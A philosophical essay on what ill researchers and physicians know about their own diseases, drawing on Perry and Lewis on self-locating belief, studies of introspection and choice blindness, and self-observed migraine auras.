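Kimberly Allison is a pathologist who examines breast tissue under the microscope to identify the kind of cancer a patient has. In March 2008, when she was 33, she became director of breast pathology at the University of Washington. Two weeks later she learned that she had breast cancer, according to the university's *Pathologist learns meaning of physician heal thyself* (2009). She had noticed a firm area in one breast, more like a shelf than a lump, but she was nursing a baby and thought nothing of it. *When the Doctor Becomes a Patient* (Mickool, 2012) reports that she was still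 sure nothing was wrong when she had a biopsy, and thought it would be interesting to see her own cells. She carried the specimen to the laboratory herself, and the next day a colleague told her it was cancer.

She told Bristow (2026), in *Under the Microscope*, that she waited a few weeks before looking at the slide. She then read it as she would have read anyone's. Her cells were swollen and had lost their tidy arrangement, as cells do in aggressive cancers. According to Newsweek, the cells' outer membranes also glowed orange, the colour of a stain that sticks to HER2, a receptor that stimulates the growth of cancer cells. Her cancer was therefore HER2-positive, the type that the drug Herceptin treats.

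Allison used this kind of evidence every day, and she had lectured on the exact type of cancer she had. She told Bristow that seeing the slide was surreal, intellectually interesting and terrifying. In her memoir, she describes herself as "under the microscope instead of looking through it". The terror was new, but it came from knowing that the cancer was hers, so it can't have been how she learned that. She had learned very little from the firmness in her breast.

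Nikki Taylor was training as a radiologist when she opened her own breast MRI and saw that the left side was bright and irregular. She recalls in *Reading scans, waiting for my own* that she recognised the signs from lectures, and later found the pathology result on a hospital computer just before a procedure. Soon afterwards she began a rotation interpreting the same kinds of images for other women. Ernie Garcia and Dusty Deming, the other two people in Newsweek's article, also recognised their own disease from images.

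### The shopper and the two gods

If Allison's slide had reached her in the day's work with the label covered, she could have identified the cancer, predicted how it would respond to treatment and written a careful report without knowing that she was ill. When someone uncovered the label, she would also have learned that she was the patient. Philosophers call this self-locating knowledge, which is knowledge of who, where or when one is.

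The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each lap, until he realised that he was the shopper he was looking for. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), he asks what he came to believe at that moment. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He could have seen himself in a mirror without realising it, pointed, and said truly, "He is making a mess." That belief would have been about Perry, but it would have made him walk faster to catch up with the man he saw. Only the thought "I am making a mess" made him stop and look in his own cart.

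If "I" is replaced with a name, the belief that John Perry is making a mess explains why Perry stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. If he had thought he was Charles de Gaulle, he would have stopped when he learned that de Gaulle was making a mess.

The same difficulty affects every impersonal description of an illness. If a description of the world contains no words such as "I", "here" or "now" and is true, it is true whoever reads it, however long it is. Suppose that Allison and a healthy colleague each say "I am ill". Allison is right and the colleague is wrong, so a description that is true for both of them can't entail "I am ill". Adding that Kimberly Allison has breast cancer makes no difference, because the colleague accepts that as well. To conclude "I am ill", Allison also needs "I am Kimberly Allison", which contains the word "I" again.

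Perry accounts for Allison's thought "I am ill" without supposing that it expresses a truth only she can grasp, though he admits that he has no knockdown argument against such private truths. He separates what a person believes from the state in which she believes it. When Allison thinks "I have cancer" and her colleague thinks "She has cancer", they believe the same thing about her but are in different states. Two patients who each think "I have cancer" are in the same kind of state, but each believes something different because the belief is about herself. The state explains what people do, since both patients will ask about treatment. Other people can believe that Allison has cancer, but only she can believe it by thinking "I have cancer".

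Lewis (1979) took a more radical view in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, using the case of two gods who know exactly which possible world they live in, and so know every proposition that is true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one found out, he would know more than before, but he would not have learned a new proposition.

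By a proposition, Lewis meant a set of possible worlds. In that sense, the god who finds out that he lives on the tallest mountain learns no new proposition, though in the everyday sense he does learn that something is the case. Lewis concluded that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone places herself among the inhabitants of worlds where it does. Someone who believes that she is ill places herself among the ill. Because a single world contains both ill and healthy people, she could know exactly which world she lives in and still not know whether she is ill.

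### Whether such thoughts need a special kind of content

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that Perry and Lewis mistook an ordinary puzzle for a special one. Torre and Weber (2019) quote their version of the supermarket story in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*. A shopper is looking for Clark Kent to tell him that he is making a mess. He keeps passing Superman, then realises that Superman is Clark Kent, stops looking and tells Superman to clean up. His behaviour changes as Perry's did, but his discovery, like the discovery that the morning star is the evening star, is not about himself.

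In an abstract for the *Stockholm Philosophy Colloquium*, Magidor calls it a "myth" that beliefs about oneself pose a special challenge. She has argued this with another of Perry's characters, the amnesiac Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in a library and reads his own biography without realising whose it is. Magidor points out that he could also read every truth about Hesperus, the evening star, and still not know whether Phosphorus, the morning star, is a planet. Sceptics can treat Lewis's gods in the same way. Ninan explains in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?* that, on their view, Lewis has shown at most that some true propositions cannot be put into words without "I". This is a problem if propositions are sets of worlds, but other theories may allow such propositions.

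Cappelen and Dever also question whether people need thoughts about themselves in order to act. In *Understanding 'I'* (2017), a review of a book by José Bermúdez, they describe a father who sees that his daughter Nora is in danger and closes the door. His beliefs are about Nora and the door, not himself. Even when an action concerns the agent, they think it can be explained by beliefs and desires that pick out the agent by name. François believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and ducks. Bermúdez objects that François might believe all this while thinking he was somebody else. Cappelen and Dever reply that explanations of action assume normal conditions. A thirsty woman's belief that there is water in the glass explains why she picks it up, although she would not have done so if she had been tied to a chair.

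This reply is less secure than it looks, because the normal condition here is that François knows he is François. Cappelen and Dever can say that a background condition need not be something the person thinks. But a reviewer of their 2013 book, *The Inessential Indexical*, argues that deliberate choices do involve such thoughts. When Margo decides to play tennis, she intends her own playing, and it would be strange to intend to perform someone else's action. Allison chose to have both breasts removed to reduce her future risk. Her surgeon may have wanted the same outcome, but could not have made that decision as Allison did.

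Torre and Weber find a further difference between the two supermarket stories. Someone who confuses Superman with Clark Kent can learn the truth from "Superman is Clark Kent", a sentence that is true whoever hears it. No such sentence is sure to help Lingens, who can read that Rudolf Lingens is lost in the library without realizing that he is Lingens. Someone has to tell him "You are Rudolf Lingens", or he has to work it out from what he can see around him. Torre and Weber concede that clearing up many ordinary mistakes about identity may also require words like "this" and "that", but they think the difference remains.

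Ninan traces the problem to philosophers' expectation that the content of a belief will both explain action and show when people agree. Allison and her colleague agree that she has cancer, and both want her to recover, so by the test of agreement they share a belief and a desire. Yet Allison goes for chemotherapy and her colleague goes back to the microscope. If we instead give the same belief to everyone who thinks "I have cancer", we can explain why they all seek treatment, but we have to say that two patients agree when each is thinking only about herself. I find this the most convincing case against the sceptics, because two shoppers who agree about who Superman is, and want the same things, have no reason to behave differently. Perry also still maintains, in Perry (2022), *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, that there are essential indexicals, at least in the sense he originally meant.

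If Perry is right, Allison's knowledge was special in its form, the way she held a belief that others shared. Perry, Lewis and their critics don't need to suppose that she knew a fact about her illness that was hidden from her colleagues.

### "That scan is mine" and "I am in pain"

Allison could have been wrong in a way that Haghdoost could not. If the laboratory had switched two specimens, she would have been right that the cells under the microscope were cancerous and wrong only about whose they were. *Self-Consciousness and Immunity* (Lane and Liang, 2011) sets out Sydney Shoemaker's 1968 definition of this kind of mistake. A statement that *a* is *F* is open to error through misidentification if the speaker can know that some particular thing is *F* and go wrong only because she mistakenly thinks that this thing is *a*. Otherwise, the statement is immune to such error.

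Lane and Liang illustrate the contrast with two baseball players who collide and get their legs entangled. The catcher sees a gash but does not at first realise that it is in his own leg. "I am bleeding", based on what he sees, is therefore open to misidentification, while "I am in pain", based on what he feels, seems not to be. He might mistake an itch for a pain, but if he is right that what he notices is a pain, he can't be wrong that it is his.

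The same words can be immune to error about who they are true of on one occasion and not on another, depending on how the speaker knows. A woman who saw a wincing face on a video screen and took it for her own might say "I am in pain" and be wrong about who was. When Haghdoost judged that he was having a migraine, he could have been wrong that it was a migraine, but apparently not about whose headache it was. In her memoir, Allison asks whether this is really happening to her. She was expressing disbelief, but taken literally, the question makes sense about a biopsy. Wittgenstein thought it would be nonsense to ask it about a headache.

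Shoemaker's explanation is that people do not identify themselves as the owners of their pains. Suppose a shopper sees a figure on a security screen and pulls at her cap to check whether the figure does the same. The test works only if she already knows that she is the one pulling her cap. If she had to identify herself to know that too, she would need another test, and so on without end. She must therefore know something about herself without identifying herself, and in such cases she cannot identify the wrong person.

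Lane and Liang think a patient called FB is a counterexample. After damage to the right side of her brain, she said her left hand belonged to her niece. When examiners blindfolded her and told her they were about to touch her left hand, she felt nothing. When they said they were about to touch her niece's hand, and touched the same place, she reported feeling it. In 36 trials where they announced a touch but did not deliver one, she never reported a touch, so she was not guessing.

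FB seems to have had a sensation and taken it for someone else's. But Langland-Hassan argues that immunity covers only introspective judgements made with "I" or "me". It rules out wrongly claiming a sensation as one's own, whereas FB wrongly disclaimed one. His own counterexample, the conjoined twins, would be a case of wrongly claiming a sensation if one sister could really feel the other's pain. Cappelen and Dever reject immunity too, and imagine someone whose pain centres are wired to another person's teeth. She could certainly be wrong about whose tooth was decaying, but it is less clear that she could be wrong about who was in pain.

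How someone learns of a condition, by feeling it or by a test, therefore does not depend on whether it is her own or another person's.

| | About oneself | About another person |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned by feeling** | Haghdoost knows that his head hurts. He could misjudge the kind of pain, but seemingly not whose it is. | Normally nobody. The conjoined twins may be an exception. |
| **Learned by test** | Allison knows that she has HER2-positive cancer. A switched specimen could make her wrong about whose it is. | An ordinary clinician knows that a patient has cancer. A switched specimen could mislead the clinician in the same way. |

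People can be in more than one cell. Before his attack, Haghdoost knew migraine as an ordinary clinician does. He then began to know his headache by feeling it and diagnosed himself. Both changes happened within a day, so it is hard to tell from his account which one impressed him. Allison's diagnosis involved only the move from other people's cancer to her own.

### How much self-location explains

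Self-locating knowledge explains several things that ill researchers say. Years of research did not prepare Allison, since she could not have learned from any study of breast cancer that she would get it. Familiar facts suddenly mattered because the survival figures in her lectures now applied to her. Mickool reports that her first reaction was "I am going to die". Self-locating knowledge also explains why someone can be so surprised by a disease without learning anything new about the disease itself.

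However, Allison delivered the specimen herself, so unlike Perry's shopper, she knew whose it was before she knew what was in it. The colleague who read the biopsy told her an ordinary fact about Kimberly Allison that was new to everyone in the laboratory. She already had the self-locating knowledge that she was Kimberly Allison, and this made the news a matter of her own survival. Only in the imagined case of the covered label is the discovery purely that the patient is oneself.

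Learning that one is the patient also does not include learning what the illness feels like. Suppose a wave of spreading depression crossed the visual cortex of a headache specialist who had never had a headache, while she was under a general anaesthetic and could feel nothing. A colleague could record the wave and tell her afterwards that she had been the patient. She would have learned something about herself from a test, as Allison did, but nothing about what an aura is like.

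The gods show that someone can know every impersonal fact about their world and still have something to learn. A physicalist might therefore hope to explain what Mary learns in the same way, without accepting non-physical facts. But anyone able to speak to the gods could end their ignorance with one sentence, "You are the one on the tallest mountain", whereas Mary already knows who and where she is. Telling her that she is the scientist in the black-and-white room would not help her to know what red looks like.

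Being a patient also does not guarantee that one understands other patients. The University of Washington reports that Allison came to feel closely connected with them, and that when a specimen came from a young woman, she wanted to write "You're going to be OK!" in the report but knew that she could not. Allison's own cancer had disappeared completely with treatment. From this she knew that such an outcome was possible, as she had already learned from her work, but not whether the young woman would have the same one.

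## What the experience of an illness leaves hidden from the sufferer

Allison had felt the firm, shelf-like formation herself, but she needed a biopsy to find out that it was cancer. Patients often don't know what is causing a symptom, how much damage the disease has done or what will happen next, even though they may know better than anyone how the symptom feels. Several researchers have made serious mistakes about their own illnesses, and their expertise did not always help.

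### Mistaking the cause

Ernie Garcia of Emory University developed software that shows how well blood reaches the heart muscle. Doctors inject a radioactive tracer, and the program displays areas with normal blood flow in bright colours and areas without it in black. According to Newsweek, Garcia had worked with heart patients for decades when he felt a sharp pain in his chest one night in April 2008. He had just eaten pasta with a lot of garlic and took the pain for heartburn. The next morning his heart was racing. Colleagues scanned him with his own software, and the black areas showed that he had had a heart attack. He had permanently lost a fifth of the function of his left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the body.

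Garcia was right that he had a sharp pain in his chest. He later explained that the heart and the oesophagus share many of the same nerves. If a heart attack and heartburn can feel alike, he could not have told them apart by paying closer attention to the pain. He needed evidence about the blood supply to his heart, and few people were better placed to get it, but he did not look because he had persuaded himself, over years of studying fatal heart disease, that he would never have it. A colleague who heard about the pain might have suspected the heart sooner.

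Dusty Deming, a specialist in colorectal cancer at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, had noticed rectal bleeding for nearly a year. He knew that it was a classic symptom of the disease he treated, but also that the vast majority of patients are at least 55. He was 31, so he assumed that he had haemorrhoids, and embarrassment made him reluctant to see a doctor. When the bleeding got worse and he had trouble moving his bowels, he finally had a colonoscopy, and he recognised a large tumour as soon as he saw the pictures. Surgeons removed parts of his colon, which an earlier visit might have saved, and gave him a permanent opening in the abdomen that drains into a bag.

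Deming reasonably judged that haemorrhoids were more likely, and a colleague with the same facts would probably have agreed. The colleague would still have had good reason to order the test, because missing a tumour is much more dangerous than missing haemorrhoids. As the patient, Deming knew about the bleeding before anyone else, but he also had a reason to keep quiet about it.

Garcia and Deming were worse at judging what was wrong with themselves than they would have been with a stranger who had the same symptoms. Their cases undermine the common thought that nobody knows an illness as well as the person who has it. The cases are consistent with the philosophical view that people know their own feelings with special security, since philosophers who hold that view do not claim that a pain reveals its cause.

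### Damage that nobody feels

Peter Piot helped discover the Ebola virus and later led global efforts against HIV. In PBS NewsHour's *Peter Piot spent his career chasing viruses. Then COVID-19 got him*, he describes falling ill on 19 March 2020. Within a few hours he had a splitting headache, a high fever, aches everywhere and exhaustion. In the emergency room he saw an X-ray that showed bacterial pneumonia and a measurement of his blood oxygen. He spent seven days in hospital on oxygen. At home he began to improve, but he gradually became short of breath and had to go back. This time the doctors found pneumonia caused by his body's inflammatory reaction to the virus.

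Piot mentions shortness of breath only at this later stage. He does not say how his breathing felt when he was first admitted, but in 2020 doctors described many people with COVID-19 who had little difficulty breathing although their blood oxygen was dangerously low. The urge to breathe depends mainly on the level of carbon dioxide in the blood. Damaged lungs can continue to clear carbon dioxide while they take up too little oxygen, so a patient may be in danger without feeling short of breath, even though a clip on the finger detects the low oxygen in seconds.

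Garcia drew the wrong conclusion from a pain, but a patient with unnoticed low oxygen, like one with high blood pressure, has no sensation to interpret. Her mistake is to assume that she is well because she feels well. Even someone who thinks that people can never overlook their own pains can accept that they overlook a condition that does not hurt.

How patients feel is also a poor guide to how their illness will develop. Piot was improving when his second pneumonia began. He said he had not known how chronic the disease could be, with lasting damage to the kidneys, lungs and heart in some people. He learned this from medicine, as he could not have known from one bad week whether he would still be ill a year later.

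### Illnesses that damage the sufferer's judgement

Kay Redfield Jamison had recently completed a doctorate in psychology and become an assistant professor of psychiatry at the University of California, Los Angeles, when she had a severe episode of mania, with hallucinations and delusions. According to Time, she did not realise she was ill until a psychoanalyst she was dating told her that she had manic-depressive illness and needed lithium. She later became a leading authority on the disorder.

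Psychiatrists call a patient's ability to recognise her own illness "insight", and mania can take it away. Jamison still had trouble after she accepted the diagnosis. Time reports that she kept going off the drug, in part because she craved the highs, even though a deep depression followed each one. After one of these cycles she attempted suicide. She was right that the highs felt wonderful, but she could predict the depression only from her history, not from how the highs felt.

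Barbara Lipska lost insight so gradually that she can compare how she reacted to symptoms before and after she lost it. She was a neuroscientist who had studied mental illness for more than 30 years and directed a collection of donated brains at the US National Institute of Mental Health. In Motherboard's *Brain Tumors Caused This Neuroscientist to Lose Her Mind*, she recalls reaching to switch on her computer in January 2015 and seeing her hand disappear when she moved it to the lower right. She moved it back and forth to check. The thought of a brain tumour terrified her, so she looked for another explanation and found online that the antibiotic she was taking could cause visual problems. This only partly reassured her, and within hours she went to her doctor, who told her that the trouble must be in her brain. Her melanoma, a skin cancer, had spread there.

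By early summer, many new tumours were growing and her brain was swollen, especially in the frontal lobe, which helps regulate emotion and judgement. One day she put dye in her hair, covered it with a plastic bag and went running in loose, revealing clothes. She got lost in her own neighbourhood and came home about two hours later with the dye dripping onto her clothes. Her husband was shocked, but she glanced in the hall mirror and saw nothing odd. In January she had noticed a small gap in her vision, tested it and sought help, yet this far more obvious change did not trouble her.

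In The Scientist's *A Neuroscientist's Journey Through Madness*, she describes how, while still going to work, she became irritated by her colleagues' minor failings, sent them emails in capital letters and suspected that they and her family were plotting against her. She could not find her car, although she parked it in the same place every day. She told Motherboard that she had been "sure that everybody else changed but not me". She was right that relations with her family had become strained, but she blamed them for it.

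Lipska failed to see that something was wrong, though she may have been perfectly aware that she was irritated. To see it, she also had to judge that the irritation was out of proportion and that she had not always been like this. Those judgements require memory, standards of behaviour and a willingness to take other people's reactions seriously, all of which depend on a healthy brain. She also says that she had lost emotions and had no "introspection". If so, she may have failed to notice some feelings, or had fewer feelings to notice. She cannot tell which now, because she remembers the events but not the emotions that went with them.

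It is difficult to say what the neuroscientist Barbara Lipska learned by being ill. She writes that her suffering taught her how the brain works and gave her a new understanding of how it feels to go insane. But in Michigan Public's *'The Neuroscientist Who Lost Her Mind' Returns From Madness* (2018), she says that her family found it more terrifying than she did, and that she was "kind of spared" the experience. She learned how badly she had behaved by interviewing them. From her own memory, she could add that her behaviour had seemed normal to her. Her relatives could not have seen that from the outside, and it would surprise anyone who imagines that people can feel themselves losing their minds. She could recognise it as part of her illness only once she had recovered and knew from other people that she had been ill.

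These failures call for different remedies. Garcia only needed to take his pain seriously enough to get a test he knew well. A patient whose oxygen is falling needs someone to measure it even though she feels no need for the test. Lipska needed other people to tell her that something was wrong, at a time when she suspected them of plotting against her.

### Why people think they act as they do

Healthy people also often do not know why they choose or judge as they do. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In their best-known study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was of the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked whether position could have made a difference,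 virtually everyone denied it.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". The experimenters later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. The word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but almost none mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

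Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves by choosing a cause that seems plausible, much as they would explain somebody else. They are right when the real cause is obvious, but for the same reason an observer would be. In one of their studies, students read a story with or without a certain passage and rated the story's emotional impact. The passage made no detectable difference, but most of those who had read it thought it had increased the impact. Students who saw the passage only afterwards predicted the same effect, so the readers' reports added nothing to what others already assumed.

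Garcia's mistake fits this pattern, although he was explaining a pain and not a choice. A large meal with garlic was an obvious and plausible cause of chest pain, while a heart attack seemed implausible to him because he had decided that he would never have heart disease.

The studies have limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson admit. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions turned out no better than their subjects' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises the more basic objection that sceptics have confused a mental process with its psychological causes. A shopper could be aware of comparing the stockings, hesitating and then settling on a pair, and still not know that their order had influenced her.

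In 2002 Wilson accepted that the 1977 article had gone too far, and he narrowed the claim to emphasise that people cannot observe the large amount of mental work that goes on unconsciously. He still doubted that they have much advantage in explaining themselves. The Association for Psychological Science's *To Know Thyself, Turn to Science* describes a study in which people judged how strongly factors such as sleep and the weather had affected their moods. They had some insight but made several errors. Other students who guessed how these factors affect people in general gave much the same answers. Wilson concluded that people's private information "doesn't seem to give us much advantage over strangers".

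Patients may be wrong about what sets off their attacks. A woman who blames her migraines on chocolate may be repeating a common belief, and a careful diary would be better evidence of the cause. But this is no reason to doubt that her head hurts. Nisbett and Wilson themselves held that a person knows what his current sensations are, and they included these among the "private facts that can be known with near certainty".

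### Switched photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that nobody was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work experimentally. In their new method, they showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Sometimes, by sleight of hand, they handed over the other photograph instead.

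In the first version, published in 2005, 120 people each made 15 choices and explained six of them, including three that had been switched. They noticed only 13 per cent of the switches at once, or 26 per cent if one includes people who said afterwards that they had noticed. People who caught one switch became suspicious of the next, so the experimenters also counted only the trials up to each person's first detection. On that count, people missed 79.6 per cent of the switches. Most of them went on to explain a choice they had not made, and these explanations were no less detailed or confident than their genuine ones. The experimenters called this "choice blindness". In a second experiment with 80 people, the detection rate was 27.5 per cent.

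Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with 30 students but added a guided interview after one of the three switched choices. The interviewer laid the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student relive the moment of choosing. He might ask her to hear the original question again, to picture the two faces and to say what she looked at first. He asked how she had chosen but never why, because "why" invites people to invent justifications. The student then turned the photograph over.

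Students detected 80 per cent of the switches after a guided interview and 33 per cent without one, although the interview gave them much longer to forget the face. Petitmengin and colleagues think that people who are not interviewed still remember their choice, but describe the picture in front of them instead of consulting that memory.

The 80 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because it includes students who said that they had noticed something only around the time the experimenters revealed the trick. Students who were interviewed detected 32 per cent of the switches as soon as they saw the photograph, against 10 per cent without the interview. The interviewer also knew which photographs were false, and there were only about two dozen such interviews. Even if the effect is real, it shows that the students remembered a face well after picturing it repeatedly, not that they accurately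 described how they had chosen it. A student could remember the right face and still be wrong about having chosen it for the smile.

More recently, in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (December 2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues questioned whether people were as blind as they seemed. They ran the experiment on a computer, with eight switches in 30 trials, and measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and reported 56 per cent of the switches at the time. Afterwards, they picked out 83 per cent of the switches they had not reported. Some who had said nothing explained that they had thought the false results were part of the experiment, and others had thought they had pressed the wrong key. Pupils widened after switches whether or not people reported them.

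These results make it likely that some people in the earlier studies also noticed the switches and kept quiet, especially since reporting one would have meant accusing the experimenter of a trick. But the second experiment, which used faces as the original did, gave weaker support. People later identified only 29 per cent of the switches they had not reported. They may have forgotten the faces, or they may never have noticed the switches. Pupil widening doesn't show which happened, because it could reflect surprise that the person never became conscious of.

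Choice blindness is also a poor test of whether people know what they are feeling now, since someone who confuses two photographs might still be wholly reliable about a toothache. The participants were explaining a mild preference between two strangers' faces that they had expressed a few seconds earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats closeness in time as part of what makes a judgement introspective, so these reports are at best borderline cases of introspection.

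### Whether people are wrong about the feeling itself

Schwitzgebel's scepticism goes further, because it concerns experiences that people are having while they judge them. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2007), he argues that people are prone to gross error about their current experience even when they reflect at length in good conditions, and that they are "not simply fallible at the margins but broadly inept".

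One of his examples is peripheral vision. Many people believe that they see a wide area clearly, with some blurring at the edges. They can test this by drawing a playing card without looking at it, holding it out to one side and moving it slowly towards the centre while staring straight ahead. They will usually have to bring it close to the middle before they can tell what it is. The region of sharp vision is only about as wide as a thumbnail at arm's length, and the eyes move it around constantly. Many people are astonished by the result, even though they have been seeing all their lives.

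Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about mental imagery. When people picture the front of their house, they find it hard to say how much of it is clear at once, whether the colours are definite and whether the picture holds still, even though the image is supposedly right in front of them. They also disagree about the answers. Emotion is harder still. Schwitzgebel reports that his wife sometimes tells him he is angry about the dishes. He honestly reflects and finds no anger, but she is usually right, because she can read his face better than he can introspect. He also cannot tell by reflection whether all instances of joy share a common feeling or whether emotions consist entirely of bodily sensations.

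Schwitzgebel's wife noticed anger that he had missed, much as Lipska's relatives noticed changes that she had missed, though nothing was wrong with his brain. If healthy people can overlook their own anger, Haghdoost's account of his gloom is more open to doubt than his account of his headache.

Defenders of introspection can reply that these mistakes are not about the feeling itself. Peels considers experiments in which people fail to notice large changes or unexpected objects in front of them, and argues that these either do not test introspection or do not show that it is unreliable about phenomenal states. A person who misses a change in a picture may judge correctly how it looks to her now but compare it badly with her memory of it.

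This reply also partly answers the playing-card test. The test measures how far to the side a person can identify a card, but her original belief was about how her visual field looked. It might look clear all over even though she could not read a card at the edge. But many people who try the test say instead that their experience was never as they had described it. Both descriptions are about how things look to them, and one must be wrong.

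Another reply to the example of the anger about the dishes is that Schwitzgebel may have been aware of his tension and tight jaw but not classified them as anger. His wife would then have corrected the label, not his awareness of the feelings. This is plausible for some cases, but if defenders call every mistake a mistake of classification, they protect only Gertler's bare thought that it feels like *this*, which is no use to a doctor.

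A more promising defence is that some feelings are easier to judge than others. In *Introspective Insecurity*, Bayne argues that Schwitzgebel's case does not justify his general pessimism, and speculates about why some experiences are more elusive. He distinguishes introspective judgements that a judgement about the world can support from those without such support. If someone judges that she seems to see a red tomato, her readiness to say that there is one supports her judgement, but nothing comparable supports her judgement of how vivid her mental image of a tomato is. Bodily pain seems closer to the first case, since a person feels it in a particular place and tends to think that something is wrong there. The place may be misleading, as Garcia's was, but it still gives the judgement some support, whereas a judgement about gloom with no particular object has much less.

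The reliability of a report also depends on how much detail it contains. Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, point out that even measurement relies on people reporting what they see, for instance that a needle lies between two marks. Such reports are reliable because the categories are so coarse that almost nobody can disagree. The same should hold for feelings. "My head hurts badly" is such a broad description that a patient would have to be in an odd condition to get it wrong, while "The pain is sharper on the left than it was an hour ago" leaves much more room for error. Schwitzgebel's examples mostly involve fine detail, or general theories about what a class of experiences has in common, so they give little reason to doubt that a person with a severe headache knows she has one.

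### What evidence could settle it

To test reports about causes, Nisbett and Wilson suggested comparing what people say about themselves with what they, or others, would say about someone else in the same circumstances. Researchers could extend this test to symptoms. Suppose that patients rate their pain after an operation, and observers who know the operation, the drugs and the time since the last dose guess the ratings. If the observers' guesses predict something independent, such as which patients will have a complication, as well as the patients' own ratings do, the patients may be relying on a shared theory about how much such operations hurt. If the patients' ratings predict it better, the patients probably get information from their feelings that the observers lack. *The Unreliability of Introspection* argues that researchers who use brain scans to study introspection must likewise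 first check that people's reports come from access to their own mental states and not from a theory of this kind.

Better experiments could also settle the dispute about switched choices. An interviewer who did not know which photographs had been switched could not steer participants towards noticing. Participants told clearly to speak up at once would have less reason to keep quiet, though the instruction would also make them more watchful.

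It is much harder to catch someone in a mistake about a present feeling, because an experimenter has to know what the feeling really was. Other measurements can help, but researchers usually learn how a measurement relates to feelings by comparing it with people's reports, so they can use it to question an unusual report but not to show that all reports are wrong. Asking more questions does not solve the problem either. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Russell Hurlburt, who is more optimistic about introspection, gave a woman they called Melanie a beeper that went off at random. Each time, she noted what she was experiencing, and the two men later questioned her about it in detail. Though they had the same notes and heard the same answers, they still disagreed at the end about how far to believe her.

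## What first-person observation adds to the science of a disease

Doctors have long published observations of their own illnesses, despite the mistakes people make about what causes their symptoms. *Personal Experience in the Study of Disease* (1909), published anonymously in the British journal *The Hospital*, argued that an ill physician is the best observer of all if his illness is chronic and not too disabling, mainly because he can observe it continuously. It argued that hospital doctors learn more than doctors in private practice because they can watch patients more continuously, and that nurses, who watch more continuously still, had sometimes made discoveries first.

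The extra time an ill physician spends with the disease gives an advantage of degree, which a nurse could reduce by staying longer with the patient. The contributor added that migraine has many symptoms and few outward signs, which makes the patient's own account especially valuable. Only Haghdoost could see his crescent, however long a nurse sat with him.

The contributor's examples include Hubert Airy, who drew his migraine auras, and Thomsen, who had myotonia, a rare condition in which the muscles are slow to relax. John Floyer and Robert Bree, physicians with asthma who lived about a century apart, each proposed a theory of its cause. Both theories were still current in 1909, so having asthma had evidently not been enough to settle what causes it. The list is also weak evidence that having a disease generally helps a doctor study it, because it leaves out ill doctors who studied themselves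 and discovered nothing.

### Drawings of an aura

According to the same article, John Abernethy joked that during an attack he could see only the "knee" and the "thigh" of his own name, meaning the letters "ne" and "thy". Someone who had never had a migraine could work out from the joke that he had lost the left side of his vision.

Hubert Airy recorded far more, as Weatherall recounts in *From “Transient Hemiopsia” to Migraine Aura* (2021). In 1854 he wrote in his diary that his first aura was "like a fortified town with bastions all round it". His father, the Astronomer Royal, who also had auras, read his son's paper on them to the Royal Society in 1870. Its coloured drawings showed the disturbance growing and moving across the visual field, and leading neurologists in Britain and France reproduced them.

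Descriptions like Airy's helped doctors argue about what happens in the brain during a migraine. A popular theory held that blood vessels supplying the visual area narrowed during the aura and then widened, causing the headache. The neurologist William Gowers saw problems with this from the beginning. Reduced blood flow should stop part of the brain from working and so cause blindness, but patients also saw sparkling lights, and the disturbance moved. The headache also often began before the aura had finished. Nobody could yet observe the brain during an attack, so the evidence against the theory came from patients' reports of their experience.

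A famous drawing can also influence later reports. When the doctor James Mackenzie published coloured pictures of his own auras, he felt he had to point out that they were less iridescent than Airy's and mostly a brilliant yellow. A less confident patient might have described the textbook aura instead of their own.

### Three millimetres a minute

In 1941 the psychologist Karl Lashley used his own migraine auras to calculate how fast a disturbance was moving through his brain. His blind spots began near the centre of his vision and drifted outwards, and he drew their outlines at timed intervals. *Predicted Selective Increase of Cortical Magnification Due to Cortical Folding* reproduces four drawings of one blind spot, with a cross for the centre of his gaze and the number of minutes since the symptoms began.

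The calculation relies on the fact that the striate cortex, an area at the back of the brain, contains a map of the visual field. The part that responds to the centre of vision lies at the very back, and the parts that respond to the edges lie further forward. If a blind spot drifts from the centre to the edge, its cause must be moving forwards along the cortex. *Cortical spreading depression in migraine* gives Lashley's figures:

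1. The striate cortex is about 67 millimetres long.
2. The disturbance took about 20 minutes to get from the centre of his visual field to the edge.
3. Dividing 67 by 20 gives a speed of a little over 3 millimetres a minute.

Only the 20-minute figure in the calculation came from Lashley's experience. He could not feel anything moving through the back of his head, and paying closer attention to the blind spot would not have told him how long his cortex was. An anatomist who had never had a migraine could have done the same calculation from his drawings. *Migraine Aura* later used the drawings too, to work out the shape of the disturbance on the cortex, and estimated that it had a front about 35 millimetres long and covered roughly 2,100 square millimetres in 20 minutes.

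Lashley's timing did not have to be very accurate. If he had been wrong by five minutes in either direction, his estimate would still have been between 2.7 and 4.5 millimetres a minute.

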